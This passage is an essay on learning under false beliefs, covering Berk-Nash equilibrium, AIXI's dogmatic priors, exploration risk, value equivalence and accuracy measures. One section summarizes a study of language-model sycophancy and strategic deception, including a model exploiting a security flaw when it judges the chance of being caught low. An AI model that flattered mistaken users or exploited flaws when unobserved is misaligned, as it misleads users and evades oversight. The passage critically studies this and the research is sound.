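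The theorem therefore allows errors that average zero, but it rules out the stronger idea that rational players must eventually discover each other's strategies. B may have done nothing wrong by the evidence-relative standard, since her forecast could be the best available to someone who can't see A's tastes.

In matching pennies, if each player always predicts that the other will stick to past frequencies, and picks the best reply, those frequencies approach the equilibrium ones. Yet the players hardly ever randomize, so their forecasts of each other's next move remain poor. An outside observer may even find their play quite regular.

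### Players who share an oracle

Some computer scientists have tried to keep both assumptions by looking for a large set of strategies that contains the best replies to itself. They can't simply let programs simulate each other, because program A would simulate program B simulating A, and neither would ever finish. A program that could predict every program would also lead to a paradox, since someone could write a program that looks up the prediction of its own output and produces the opposite.

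Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed a way around this in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). They describe a device, called an oracle, that any program can query to find out whether a given program will output 1 with a probability above p, even if that program also uses the oracle. The oracle must answer correctly if the true probability is above or below p, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it is itself more likely than not to output 1, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes or no with equal chances, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2, so the random answer is allowed and there is no paradox.

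Leike and colleagues used this device to build a set of strategies with a grain of truth. The set contains every strategy an ordinary computer can follow, as well as optimal strategies for agents who give some probability to everything in the set. These agents can therefore allow for opponents who reason just as they do.

Such agents may still fail if they don't know what game they are in. In one of Leike and colleagues' examples, two such agents play matching pennies. One repeats heads, heads, tails while the other always shows heads, so the first wins two rounds in three. Neither ever tries anything else, because each is nearly certain that leaving its current routine would mean a reward of zero forever. Leike and colleagues prove that if the agents use Thompson sampling instead, the probability that each is close to its best reply approaches 1. An agent using Thompson sampling picks a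 hypothesis at random according to its credences, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. But such an agent isn't always maximizing expected utility by its own beliefs, so this result also relaxes one of the two assumptions.

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) proved that players who maximize expected utility, know the game and share a reflective oracle meet Kalai and Lehrer's condition. In repeated matching pennies, players who care little about the future come to show heads and tails about half the time each.

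Nachbar's theorem doesn't apply to these players. It requires that for every random strategy in the set, the set also contains a deterministic strategy that takes only actions the random strategy would take with more than some minimum probability. Some random strategies in this set have no matching deterministic strategy. Foster and Young's theorem doesn't apply either, because it needs payoffs that can vary by arbitrary real numbers, and here payoffs are described by programs, of which there are only countably many. The oracle's random answers also influence the players' beliefs enough to make heads and tails exactly equal in value. Foster and Young's players could have reached that equality only by a coincidence with probability zero.

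So perfect rationality and good prediction are compatible in principle, but only for players with access to a reflective oracle, and no computer can act as one. An ordinary program can produce a series of guesses that approach the oracle's answers, but it can't determine when they are close enough. All the players must also use the same oracle, and Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see what could justify that assumption for people. They speculate that it might be reasonable for agents who cooperate to some extent, such as members of a common culture, but in matching pennies each player wants the other to predict wrongly.

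## Whether experience corrects false beliefs

An agent who keeps updating correctly might expect to learn the truth about the weather eventually, since the weather doesn't respond to her forecasts the way an opponent at matching pennies does. Theorems on converging opinions support this expectation, but they assume that evidence keeps arriving whatever she does and that she starts with some credence in the truth, and either assumption may fail.

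### The untried gamble

Suppose that in every round an agent can take a sure 0.5 or a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise nothing. The gamble is the better choice, but the agent has credence 0.8 that the chance of winning is 0.4 and credence 0.2 that it is 0.7. It therefore expects 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.46 from the gamble and takes the sure 0.5. This choice gives it no evidence about the gamble, so its credences and its choice stay the same in the next round. If the agent looks only one round ahead, it will never take the gamble, and experience will never correct its credences, even though they are coherent and it gives the true chance some credence.

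Looking further ahead can help an agent correct a false belief, but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose the agent tries the gamble once, tries again only if it wins, and stays with the gamble if it wins both times. By its own credences, the agent expects to lose 0.044 on these trials and gain 0.0068 in each later round, so the plan is worthwhile if at least seven more rounds follow. But a gamble that wins 70% of the time still has a 51% chance of failing at least once in two tries. The agent would then go back to the sure 0.5 and never learn how often the gamble wins. A more patient agent would try for longer, but it could also have bad luck and stop. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) points out that economists have long known that agents can optimally end up with false beliefs when experiments are costly.

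### A truth outside the model

Now suppose the agent can conceive of only two chances, 0.2 and 0.4. Its model is misspecified, meaning the true chance is not among its hypotheses. Neither 0.2 nor 0.4 would make the gamble worth 0.5, so assume the agent can also try it for free as often as it likes.

A win is twice as likely if the chance of winning is 0.4 as if it is 0.2, and a loss is three quarters as likely. After seven wins and three losses, the agent's odds on 0.4 have grown by a factor of 2⁷ × 0.75³ = 54. The agent soon becomes almost certain that the chance is 0.4, and it gives up the gamble when the free tries end.

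The Kullback-Leibler divergence, the sum in Blume and Easley's survival index, measures how badly a hypothesis fits the results in the long run. If the true chance is 0.7, the divergence is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.6) = 0.18 for the hypothesis of 0.4, and 0.58 for the hypothesis of 0.2. The difference is 0.40, so each try multiplies the odds on 0.4 over 0.2 by about e^0.40, or 1.49, on average. With more experience, this agent therefore becomes more confident that the chance is 0.4, although it is 0.7.

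An onlooker would doubt that the chance is 0.4, because the probability of 70 or more wins in 100 tries would then be about one in a billion. But Bayes' rule only compares the agent's hypotheses with each other, and 0.2 explains the wins even worse than 0.4 does. To notice the problem, the agent would have to check whether its best hypothesis fits the results well enough. To correct it, the agent would also need another hypothesis to consider.

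### Berk-Nash equilibrium

Esponda and Pouzo developed a general account of where the choices and beliefs of such agents settle. Suppose a single agent chooses act x with probability σ(x) and then observes a consequence y, whose true probability is Q(y | x). Each hypothesis θ in the agent's model gives y a probability Q_θ(y | x) instead. The misfit of a hypothesis is its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth, weighted by how often the agent chooses each act:

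$$K(\sigma,\theta) = \sum_x \sigma(x) \sum_y Q(y \mid x)\, \ln\frac{Q(y \mid x)}{Q_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

The strategy σ is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if there are credences μ over the hypotheses such that:

1. every act with σ(x) > 0 has the highest expected payoff given μ, and
2. μ gives positive credence only to hypotheses that minimize K(σ, θ).

With several players, each must meet both conditions given how the others play. A Nash equilibrium keeps the first condition but requires beliefs to be correct. Esponda and Pouzo prove that, under mild conditions on the players' models, every game with finitely many acts and outcomes has a Berk-Nash equilibrium. They also prove that if the behaviour of learners like these converges, it converges to such an equilibrium.

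Acts that the agent never chooses have weight σ(x) = 0, so they drop out of the sum. If the agent always takes the sure 0.5, every hypothesis about the gamble has a misfit of zero, so the second condition allows any credences. Always taking the sure 0.5 is therefore an equilibrium for both of the agents above. Economists call an equilibrium self-confirming when the agent's beliefs match everything it observes but may be wrong about acts it never tries.

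Always gambling is also an equilibrium for the agent whose hypotheses are 0.4 and 0.7, because the gamble's results would lead it to settle on 0.7. One long enough run of tries could move that agent from the bad equilibrium to the good one. No number of tries will help the agent that conceives only of 0.2 and 0.4, because the results would lead it to settle on 0.4, which is a reason to stop.

People can also keep trying every option and still be wrong. In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, based on a story told by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, an instructor watches a student perform, praises or criticizes him, and watches him perform again. Her comments have no effect, and the two performances are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. But she overlooks regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme performances to be followed by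 more ordinary ones, and assumes that the second performance is the first plus the effect of her comment plus noise.

If a teacher criticizes below-average performances and praises the rest, the students she criticizes improve by 0.8 standard deviations on average, and those she praises get worse by the same amount. She concludes that criticism works and praise does harm, so she starts criticizing some good performances. Suppose an insincere comment lowers her payoff by twice the performance's distance from the average. In equilibrium, she criticizes every performance less than 0.88 standard deviations above average, which is 81% of them. Every class she teaches confirms her opinion. If her model had allowed for regression to the mean, she would have learned from the same data that her comments have no effect.

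A false model doesn't always lead to a bad choice. Esponda and Pouzo also describe a worker whose tax rate rises with income, although she thinks it is constant. If she assumes that extra earnings are taxed at the same rate as her income as a whole, she underestimates the tax on them and works too much. If she instead fits a straight line to the taxes she pays at different incomes, she gets the average rate on extra earnings right and works exactly as much as she should.

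### Learning that makes decisions worse

The instructor's learning made her choices worse, because she began to criticize good performances, which left her worse off and did not help her students. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, identify a broad class of situations in which learning leads an overconfident person "systematically away from the correct belief" and lowers his performance.

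For example, a manager's output might equal her own ability plus her team's quality, minus half the gap between how much work she delegates and how much the team's quality warrants. Her ability and the team's quality are both 10. At first she rates the team correctly, but she is certain that her own ability is 12. After each quarter, she works out what team quality would explain the latest result and delegates accordingly.

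| Quarter | Team quality she assumes | Output she expects | Output she gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 22 | 20 |
| 2 | 8.67 | 20.67 | 19.33 |
| 3 | 7.78 | 19.78 | 18.89 |
| Long run | 6 | 18 | 18 |

The first result disappoints her. She can't blame herself, so she blames the team and delegates less. That lowers output, which seems to confirm that the team is poor. She keeps lowering her opinion of the team until her forecasts match the results. If she had ignored the results and kept her first opinion of the team, she would have produced 20 every quarter.

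Underconfidence does less damage. If she were certain that her ability was 8, she would at first credit the team with her unexpectedly good results and delegate too much. The resulting fall in output would then correct her opinion of the team instead of making it less accurate. She would end up estimating the team's quality at 11.33 and producing 19.33. *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* calls this learning "self-limiting". *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* supports the theory with laboratory results, reporting that letting a biased person experiment and gather new information was sometimes counterproductive.

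The manager's problem depends on her being certain of her ability. Lemoine (2018), in *Rationally Misplaced Confidence*, finds that people who learn about their own abilities can still be wrong about them on average. If people try harder when they are confident, and believe that effort reliably improves results, they lose overconfidence faster than underconfidence and end up underconfident on average. If they believe that effort exposes them more to chance, they end up overconfident. The problem is similar to the untried gamble but milder, because people's confidence affects what they do and so how quickly results can correct them.

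### Obedience out of fear

AIXI, an idealized agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, helps test whether failures to correct false beliefs are limited to narrow or short-sighted agents, because it is neither. It gives some probability to every environment a computer program could describe, updates by Bayes' rule, and maximizes its expected reward over the whole future, giving later rewards less weight. No computer could run it, but we might expect it to learn the truth from experience if any agent could.

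Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that this depends on its prior. Take any policy a computer could follow, however pointless, and any small number ε. Let ξ be an ordinary prior over environments. Now imagine an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows the policy, but gives it zero reward forever once it deviates. Leike and Hutter combine the two into a new prior:

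$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

1. While AIXI follows the policy, ν and ξ make the same predictions, so nothing it sees can favour one over the other. Its credence in ν stays at 1/(1 + ε).
2. If it deviates, it can expect a reward only if ν is false. Rewards are at most 1, so deviating is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.
3. It therefore follows the policy for as long as it expects more than ε from doing so.

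With ε = 0.01, AIXI is 99% sure that departing from its prescribed policy means disaster, so it will follow any prescribed policy that it expects to earn more than 1% of the maximum reward. When predicting a sequence of bits, it might follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than tossing a coin. The agents in the previous section who never left their routines at matching pennies also expected disaster if they did.

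AIXI's forecasts of what it will see under its own policy still become accurate. Its problem is foresight, whereas the one-step agent never tried the gamble because it was short-sighted. Leike and Hutter note that an AIXI that cared only about its next reward would succeed at predicting bits, because no threat about the future could deter it.

They regard such priors as unnatural, but it is hard to say what a natural one would be. AIXI's prior favours environments with short descriptions, and a description's length depends on the programming language. Requiring that programs in an ordinary language not become much longer in AIXI's language wouldn't exclude the dogmatic prior, because with ε = 0.01 those programs need at most 7 extra bits. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves a version of the result for other classes of environments.

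### Rituals and cobras

Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, study agents with false beliefs about cause and effect. They call a belief and an act a steady state if the act is optimal given the belief and the act's results never change the belief.

The imaginary Aition tribe has always performed a ritual before dawn each day because it believes the sun would not rise otherwise. The sun then rises, as the tribe's theory predicts. In the formal version, a day with the ritual and the sun is worth 9 to the tribe, and it expects 0 from a day without the ritual. Skipping the ritual once would refute the theory, but the tribe is certain the theory is true and sees no point in trying, so its behavior is a steady state.

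In the other main example, a colonial governor in India pays a bounty for dead cobras, expecting a result worth −1 instead of the −2 he would get by doing nothing. But people breed cobras for the bounty, many escape, and the result is worth −5. His theory can't explain this, so he adopts the true one and withdraws the bounty.

The governor was as certain of his theory as the Aitions were of theirs. He learned the truth because the true theory and his false one made different predictions about the act that looked best to him. The act that looked best to the Aitions was one for which their theory and the true one made the same prediction, so whether they would ever learn the truth was partly a matter of luck.

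Ordinary Bayesian updating has no rule for what an agent should believe after observing something it gave probability zero. Halpern and colleagues therefore give their agents fallback beliefs for these cases, which is how the governor reaches the truth. Fallback beliefs would not help the agent that considers only chances of 0.2 and 0.4. Any run of wins and losses is possible under both hypotheses, so that agent never observes anything it gave probability zero.

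Such an agent may never settle on one belief. In another example, someone chooses between left and right each round, and each wins half the time. She believes that one wins 75% of the time and the other 50%, but doesn't know which. If she keeps choosing right, it wins half the time, which convinces her that left is the better option. She switches to left, which also wins half the time, so she eventually switches back, and she continues alternating this way forever.

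An agent might suspect that its model is missing something without knowing what. Halpern and colleagues represent this by assigning each act a probability of producing a surprise, and a value to surprises. Such an agent will sometimes experiment, mainly when its known options are poor. The Aitions already get a sunrise every day, so they would probably keep praying rather than experiment.

### Language models that flatter and deceive

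In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) use these ideas to explain three faults in language models: sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), hallucination and strategic deception. They argue that these faults persist because the models choose optimally given false beliefs about the world.

In their theory of sycophancy, a model either agrees with a mistaken user or corrects him. Users approve of agreement with probability p_S and of correction with probability p_H. But the model assumes that the two probabilities add up to 1, so that if agreement wins approval with probability θ, correction wins it with probability 1 − θ. If it agrees in a fraction π of cases, the value of θ that best fits its experience is

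$$\theta^* = \pi\, p_S + (1-\pi)(1-p_H)$$

The model assumes that if users approve of a share θ* of agreements, they approve of 1 − θ* of corrections, so it prefers to agree when θ* is above 0.5. Suppose that users actually approve of 60% of agreements and 90% of corrections. A model that always agrees estimates θ* at 0.6, infers that only 40% of corrections would win approval, and keeps agreeing. A model that always corrects estimates θ* at 0.1 and keeps correcting. Both habits are Berk-Nash equilibria. If users instead approve of 20% of agreements and 40% of corrections, neither habit lasts. A model that always agrees infers that 80% of corrections would win approval and switches to correcting, while one that always corrects infers that 60% of agreements would win approval and switches to agreeing.

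Their first main theorem covers every case. If p_H is above 0.5 and p_S is below 0.5, honesty is the only behaviour that can persist. If a model estimated the two probabilities separately and correctly, p_H would only need to be higher than p_S for the same result. Their theory of hallucination uses the same mathematics with different names for the acts.

The theorem on deception concerns a model that can report a security flaw for a guaranteed reward of 10, or exploit it for a reward of 100 if the model isn't caught and −100 if it is. Exploiting has the higher expected reward if the chance of getting caught is below 0.45. Suppose the true chance is above 0.45, but the model can consider only chances within a certain range.

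| Chances it can conceive of | Behaviour in equilibrium | Behaviour that can persist |
|---|---|---|
| All below 0.45 | Exploit | Exploit |
| Some below and some above | Report | Report or exploit |
| All above 0.45 | Report | Report |

A model in the top row is like the agent that can't conceive of a good gamble, except that its error makes it reckless. However often somebody catches it, its estimate of the chance of being caught settles at the highest value it can consider, which is still too low to deter it.

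The theorems are sound given their assumptions, but they may not describe real language models. Xu and colleagues tested six models released in 2024 and 2025, including versions of Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT. In the sycophancy experiment, a user made a false statement, such as that the earth is flat, and the model chose between "agree" and "correct". Its instructions were to maximize a satisfaction score of 0 or 1, and at each of 50 steps it saw its ten most recent choices and scores. The researchers varied the two approval probabilities over a 10 × 10 grid.

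The results broadly matched the theory. Models rarely agreed when only correction was usually rewarded, and nearly always agreed when only agreement was. They varied widely from run to run when both were usually rewarded, and switched between the two most often when neither was.

The experiment doesn't show that false beliefs were the cause, because the researchers recorded only the models' choices. A rule with no beliefs, which repeats an answer that scored 1 and switches after a 0, would also mostly agree when only agreement usually scored 1. It would switch on 69% of steps with approval probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4, compared with 16% for 0.6 and 0.9. A model that kept agreeing when both answers usually scored 1 may just have tried correction too rarely, without assuming that the two probabilities add up to 1. Xu and colleagues write that their results "definitively" rule out standard equilibrium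 models. They could have tested their explanation more directly by taking a model that always agreed and asking it how often it expected corrections to score 1.

A more serious problem with the deception experiment is that Xu and colleagues created the three kinds of agent in the table by writing different instructions. They told the overconfident one that it was a hacker who put the risk of getting caught below 10% and should "rarely update this belief, even after failures". It exploited the flaw nearly every time, even when it was certain to get caught. They told the pessimistic one that it was a cautious security researcher who put the risk above 90%, and that "Safety is your highest priority". It almost never exploited the flaw, even when nobody ever caught it. They told the third to estimate the risk from experience but keep its estimate between 10% and 60%. It exploited the flaw less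 as the risk rose, but often didn't stop entirely when the risk was above 45%.

A model might follow such instructions without believing any of them. The instructions also changed the models' roles and priorities along with their estimates of risk, so the experiment can't separate a model's beliefs from its goals. Okcu and colleagues tried to measure the two separately in their grid experiment. The instruction experiment shows that instructions can make a model ignore its results, but not that models learn such false beliefs in training or that these beliefs explain why deployed models deceive people.

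### Whether rationality requires tests

By the belief-relative standard, an agent that never tries the gamble does nothing wrong. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, propose a standard that it fails. They consider an agent that faces an endless series of decisions. In each round t it chooses an act, estimates its reward as e_t, and receives a reward r_t between 0 and 1. A hypothesis, in their sense, recommends an act each round and promises a reward h_t. The agent has to meet two conditions. It must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run:

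$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t - r_t) \le 0$$

It also needs grounds for rejecting hypotheses. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must follow its recommendation in some set of test rounds M, and the record of the hypothesis in those rounds must fall without limit as the agent goes on rejecting it:

$$\sum_{t \in M,\; t \le T} (r_t - h_t) \to -\infty$$

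An agent that always takes the sure 0.5, and estimates 0.5, rejects the hypothesis "take the gamble and expect 0.69" in every round without ever testing it, which breaks the second condition. If the agent instead tests the hypothesis repeatedly, the gamble pays 0.7 on average, so the record rises by about 0.01 per test. The agent can't keep rejecting a hypothesis that pays more than predicted, so its own estimate must eventually be at least 0.69. Since it must not overestimate, it must also earn at least 0.69 on average, which requires gambling in at least 95% of rounds.

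This also helps the agent that can conceive only of chances of 0.2 and 0.4. The hypothesis specifies only what to do and what to expect, not how the gamble works. As long as the agent considers simple hypotheses like this one, it can learn to gamble without ever having a true model of it.

A computer can meet the standard in only slightly more time than it takes to run the hypotheses. Oesterheld and colleagues describe an auction in which hypotheses bid for control of each decision. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward, so a hypothesis that overestimates its rewards runs out of money. Hypotheses also receive small allowances, which shrink over time but add up without limit, so even a bankrupt hypothesis eventually gets another chance. The theory also handles Savage's problem about the digits of pi. An agent that can't predict remote binary digits better than chance learns to value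 a bet on one at half the prize, without having to be logically omniscient.

However, the standard applies only to the long run. An agent can't violate it with any single choice, or even with its first million, so the woman who sells her house to mine cheese on the moon could still meet it. Oesterheld and colleagues also deliberately consider only the reward for the present decision, not how that decision affects later ones.

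### When a test could be fatal

Ignoring those effects does little harm if every mistake is small. Suppose the gamble really pays only 30% of the time, so that an agent loses an average of 0.2 per test. An agent that tests it in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on will make 20 tests in the first million rounds and lose about 4 in total. But if each test also carries a 1% risk of death, the agent has an 18% chance of dying in that time. If it survives, it has to keep testing, so it will almost certainly die eventually.

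*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a more general result about agents that are certain to end up acting as well as possible, given where they find themselves, in every environment that a computer program could describe. An untried course of action might always lead to something better, so such an agent has to keep trying everything. As a result, any event will either happen or become impossible for the agent to bring about. The agent will therefore either destroy itself or lose the ability to, which for an advanced agent would mean losing much of its power to act. The proof assumes that no course of action gives nearly the maximum reward forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring.

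*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that more exploration, for example by Thompson sampling, can alleviate AIXI's problem with bad priors. But exploration has risks that make it a less attractive remedy. Leike and Hutter warn that one such exploring agent has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The agent can also meet the formal standard for optimality by falling into a trap, because even the best policy does badly from there.

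Cohen and colleagues suggest letting a mentor explore for the agent. Their agent, Mentee, hands control to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more that way. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor and rarely asks for help. The approach is only as safe as the mentor, but it resembles how people learn from others which mushrooms are poisonous.

So rationality can't require an agent to test all its beliefs. It seems reasonable to require a test when the agent could recover from a bad result and would use the answer often enough to make the test worthwhile. The agent with the gamble should try it if it has many rounds ahead. The man with the old gas heater should buy the tester instead of lighting the heater to find out.

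AIXI could not recover from eternal punishment, so given its beliefs, refusing to risk it is as sensible as refusing to test whether a fall from a cliff is fatal. But we have evidence about falls, from other people's accidents and from what happens to things we drop, while AIXI has no evidence of punishment, since its credence in the disaster hasn't changed from the start. We can therefore fault AIXI by the evidence-relative standard, but only if we have an account of which priors are reasonable before any evidence, such as Comesaña's single correct probability function.

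The Aitions could also say that their test is too dangerous because it risks the sun. Someone could learn about the gamble by watching another player, but the Aitions couldn't test their belief by watching a neighbouring tribe that sleeps late, because they could say that their own prayers make the sun rise for everyone. They would need a rival theory of the sun that they could test while still praying every morning, for example by using it to predict an eclipse.

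## How accurate a model success requires

The Aitions are wrong about why the sun rises, but their mistake does little more than make them start the day early. Their theory can be badly wrong without doing them much harm because they use it for only one decision.

Suppose an agent can choose act A, which succeeds with probability 0.9, or act B, which succeeds with probability 0.6. The agent thinks the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.5. It underestimates both probabilities and the difference between them, but it still chooses A, as it would with any estimates that ranked A above B. If a third act, C, becomes available, and the agent correctly believes that C succeeds with probability 0.8, it switches to C and its chance of success falls from 0.9 to 0.8. Its estimate of A is no worse than before, but the size of the error now affects which act it chooses.

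### Models that are good enough for a purpose

Computer scientists have made this precise in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards. A model there consists of the reward for each act and the transition probabilities, which are the chances that an act in one state leads to each possible next state. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that we should distinguish between models only if they differ in the calculations that the agent will use them for. The basic calculation is

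$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S')\,\right]$$

Here π is the agent's policy, the rule it uses to pick an act A in state s. The immediate reward is r, S' is the next state, v gives the value of each state, and γ is the weight given to the future. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and value functions if this calculation gives the same result in both models for every policy and value function in the set.

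A woman can take a train into town. If she does, she will come out at the north exit or the south exit, or the train will get stuck. The table compares the true probabilities of these outcomes with those in two models.

| | North exit | South exit | Stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Model with the exits swapped | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Model that exaggerates delays | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

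If either exit is worth 10 to her and getting stuck is worth 0, the train is really worth 8. The model with the exits swapped also gives 8, so it is value equivalent to the truth for this purpose. The model that exaggerates delays gives 7, so if a taxi is worth 7.5, she will wrongly take the taxi if she relies on it. Yet this model is much closer to the truth by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0.03 for it and 1.17 for the model with the exits swapped.

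Grimm and colleagues prove that the usual way of fitting a model, which picks the one that makes the observed transitions most probable, can miss a value-equivalent model even when one is available. This matters most for bounded agents, which may do better with a model that leaves out what they don't need. Grimm and colleagues think the value equivalence principle helps explain the success of programs such as MuZero, which uses a learned model to plan its moves in games. A follow-up, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), likewise argues that classical methods may model irrelevant aspects of the environment because they ignore how the agent will use the model.

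The swapped exits matter as soon as her purpose changes. If she has to meet someone at the north exit, only that exit is worth 10. The train is then worth 1, but the swapped model gives 7. Each new purpose can rule out more models. Grimm and colleagues show that if the rewards are known and there are finitely many states and acts, a set with as many independent value functions as states and as many independent policies as acts rules out every model but the true one. With 20 states and 5 acts, 20 such value functions and 5 such policies are enough. But not every new purpose adds a test. If she can already value the train correctly for someone who wants either exit and for someone who wants only the north exit, she can also value it correctly for someone who wants only the south exit.

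### Accuracy as an average of practical losses

The same credence can also be good enough for one decision but not for another. In *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, Levinstein (2017) describes Alice deciding whether to take an umbrella. If it rains, she loses 1 with the umbrella and 4 without it. If it stays dry, she loses 2 with it and nothing without it. With a credence of x in rain, she expects to lose 2 − x if she takes it and 4x if she doesn't, so she should take it if x is above 0.4. Credences of 0.39 and 0.01 are equally good for this decision because both lead her to leave the umbrella at home.

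But Alice often forms a credence before she knows what she will use it for. She may also have to decide whether to buy baseball tickets or cancel a picnic, and each decision has its own threshold q, the credence at which her best choice changes. Levinstein gives each threshold a weight m(q), which combines how likely she is to face such a decision with how much would be at stake. If her credence in rain is x, her expected loss is

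$$g_1(x)=\int_x^1 (1-q)\,m(q)\,dq \quad\text{if it rains, and}\quad g_0(x)=\int_0^x q\,m(q)\,dq \quad\text{if it stays dry.}$$

If it rains, she makes the wrong choice in decisions with thresholds above her credence, because she didn't prepare for rain. If it stays dry, she makes the wrong choice in those with thresholds below her credence.

The statistician Mark Schervish discovered the connection between these losses and accuracy in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989). With equal weight on every threshold, the loss when it rains is (1 − x)²/2, which is half the Brier score. Other weights produce other measures of inaccuracy, all of them proper, meaning that nobody expects another credence to score better than her own. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) also states the converse, that every sufficiently regular proper measure for a yes-or-no event comes from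 some weighting of thresholds.

This helps explain why some natural measures of inaccuracy are bad ones. One such measure is the plain distance between a credence and the truth. Someone with a credence of 0.9 in rain would expect an error of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, but if she raised her credence to 1 without any new evidence, she would expect an error of only 0.1. Philosophers who value accuracy for its own sake find it hard to say what is wrong with this measure. Levinstein answers that no mixture of decisions would produce it.

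The right measure of accuracy depends on the decisions someone expects to face. Levinstein's example is your credence that your house will burn down this year. If the house is worth $300,000, full insurance is worth about $3,000 to you with a credence of 0.01 and $30 with a credence of 0.0001, ignoring risk aversion. But if the house burns down, the two credences get almost the same Brier score, 0.980 and 0.9998. The logarithmic score, which puts more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1, is twice as high for the lower credence, at 9.2 compared with 4.6. Doctors' errors also differ greatly in how much harm they do, and *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) builds on Schervish's result to evaluate clinical predictions.

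To measure the effect of the agent's error about act A, suppose the agent must choose between A and an alternative whose chance of success it knows, and that this chance is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The agent chooses wrongly when the alternative's chance is between 0.55 and 0.9. On average, the error lowers the agent's chance of success by 0.35²/2, or about 0.06. In the same kind of choice, the agent's smaller error about B lowers that chance by 0.1²/2 = 0.005.

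These are averages, so a more accurate estimate can still lead to a worse choice. Suppose an act succeeds half the time and the alternative succeeds with probability 0.45. An estimate of 0.4 for the act is more accurate than one of 0.7, but it leads an agent to choose the alternative, while the estimate of 0.7 leads to the better choice. Levinstein also assumes that Alice's credence doesn't influence the weather and that she doesn't care about the credence itself. Without these assumptions, accuracy and practical success can diverge more seriously.

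### Whether evolution favours accurate perception

Natural selection favours accurate senses only if they help animals survive and reproduce. In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021), Chetan Prakash, Donald Hoffman and colleagues argued that selection generally doesn't favour them. They compared a "truth" strategy, which works out the most probable state of the world and acts on it, with a "fitness" strategy, which tracks only the average payoff that goes with each perception.

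Suppose an animal sees a red bush and a green one. The red bush has a 60% chance of bearing ripe fruit, worth 10, and is otherwise worthless. The green one has a 60% chance of bearing unripe fruit, worth 5, and a 40% chance of bearing nuts, worth 15. An animal using the truth strategy concludes that the red bush has ripe fruit and the green one has unripe fruit, so it goes to the red bush and gets 6 on average. An animal using the fitness strategy goes to the green bush and gets 9 on average.

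Prakash and colleagues proved that if we choose the payoffs and prior probabilities at random, the fitness strategy does strictly better with probability at least (N − 3)/(N − 1), where N is the number of perceptions the animal can tell apart. This lower bound is about 78% for 10 perceptions and 98% for 100.

The theorem is a good argument against acting on a single best guess, but it doesn't show that inaccurate credences are better than accurate ones. The truth strategy does badly because it keeps only the most probable state. An animal that kept accurate credences of 0.6 and 0.4 for each bush, and used them to work out the expected payoffs, would also go to the green one. The theorem does show that an animal with one fixed purpose can manage without credences about the world, since it only needs to remember a payoff for each colour.

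Marlene Berke and colleagues replied in 2022, in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, that animals rarely have only one purpose. Someone looking at a stick may want kindling for a fire or a weapon for self-defence, but the stick looks the same when her goal changes. If perception showed her only how well the stick would burn, it would be little help in choosing a weapon. Berke and colleagues ran evolutionary simulations in which the same perceptions had to serve several independent goals. As the number of goals grew, the difference between perceiving usefulness and perceiving the world accurately disappeared.

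This argument seems the better one for animals with varied lives, and it closely matches the value-equivalence result, in which adding purposes rules out false models. It assumes that the goals are independent and that perception stays the same when the goals change. It supports accuracy only about features that affect some goal, so people's blindness to ultraviolet light is not evidence against it.

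### Reading a model off an agent's choices

A baseball player using the gaze heuristic doesn't need a model of the ball's path, and some researchers hoped to build intelligent machines on the same principle. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent can do without an internal one if it keeps reacting to what it senses. A theorem that Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970 is often cited as proof of the opposite view, that any good regulator of a system must be a model of it. But the theorem's conditions are so loose that they allow a "model" that assigns the same act to every state.

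The dispute is partly about words. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the meaning of "world model" is still surprisingly ambiguous, and that we can view even a policy as containing one implicitly. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, turned that last idea into a theorem. They assume an environment with these features:

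- It has finitely many states, and the agent can always see which one it is in.
- Its transition probabilities never change.
- The agent has at least two acts, and it can eventually get from any state to any other.

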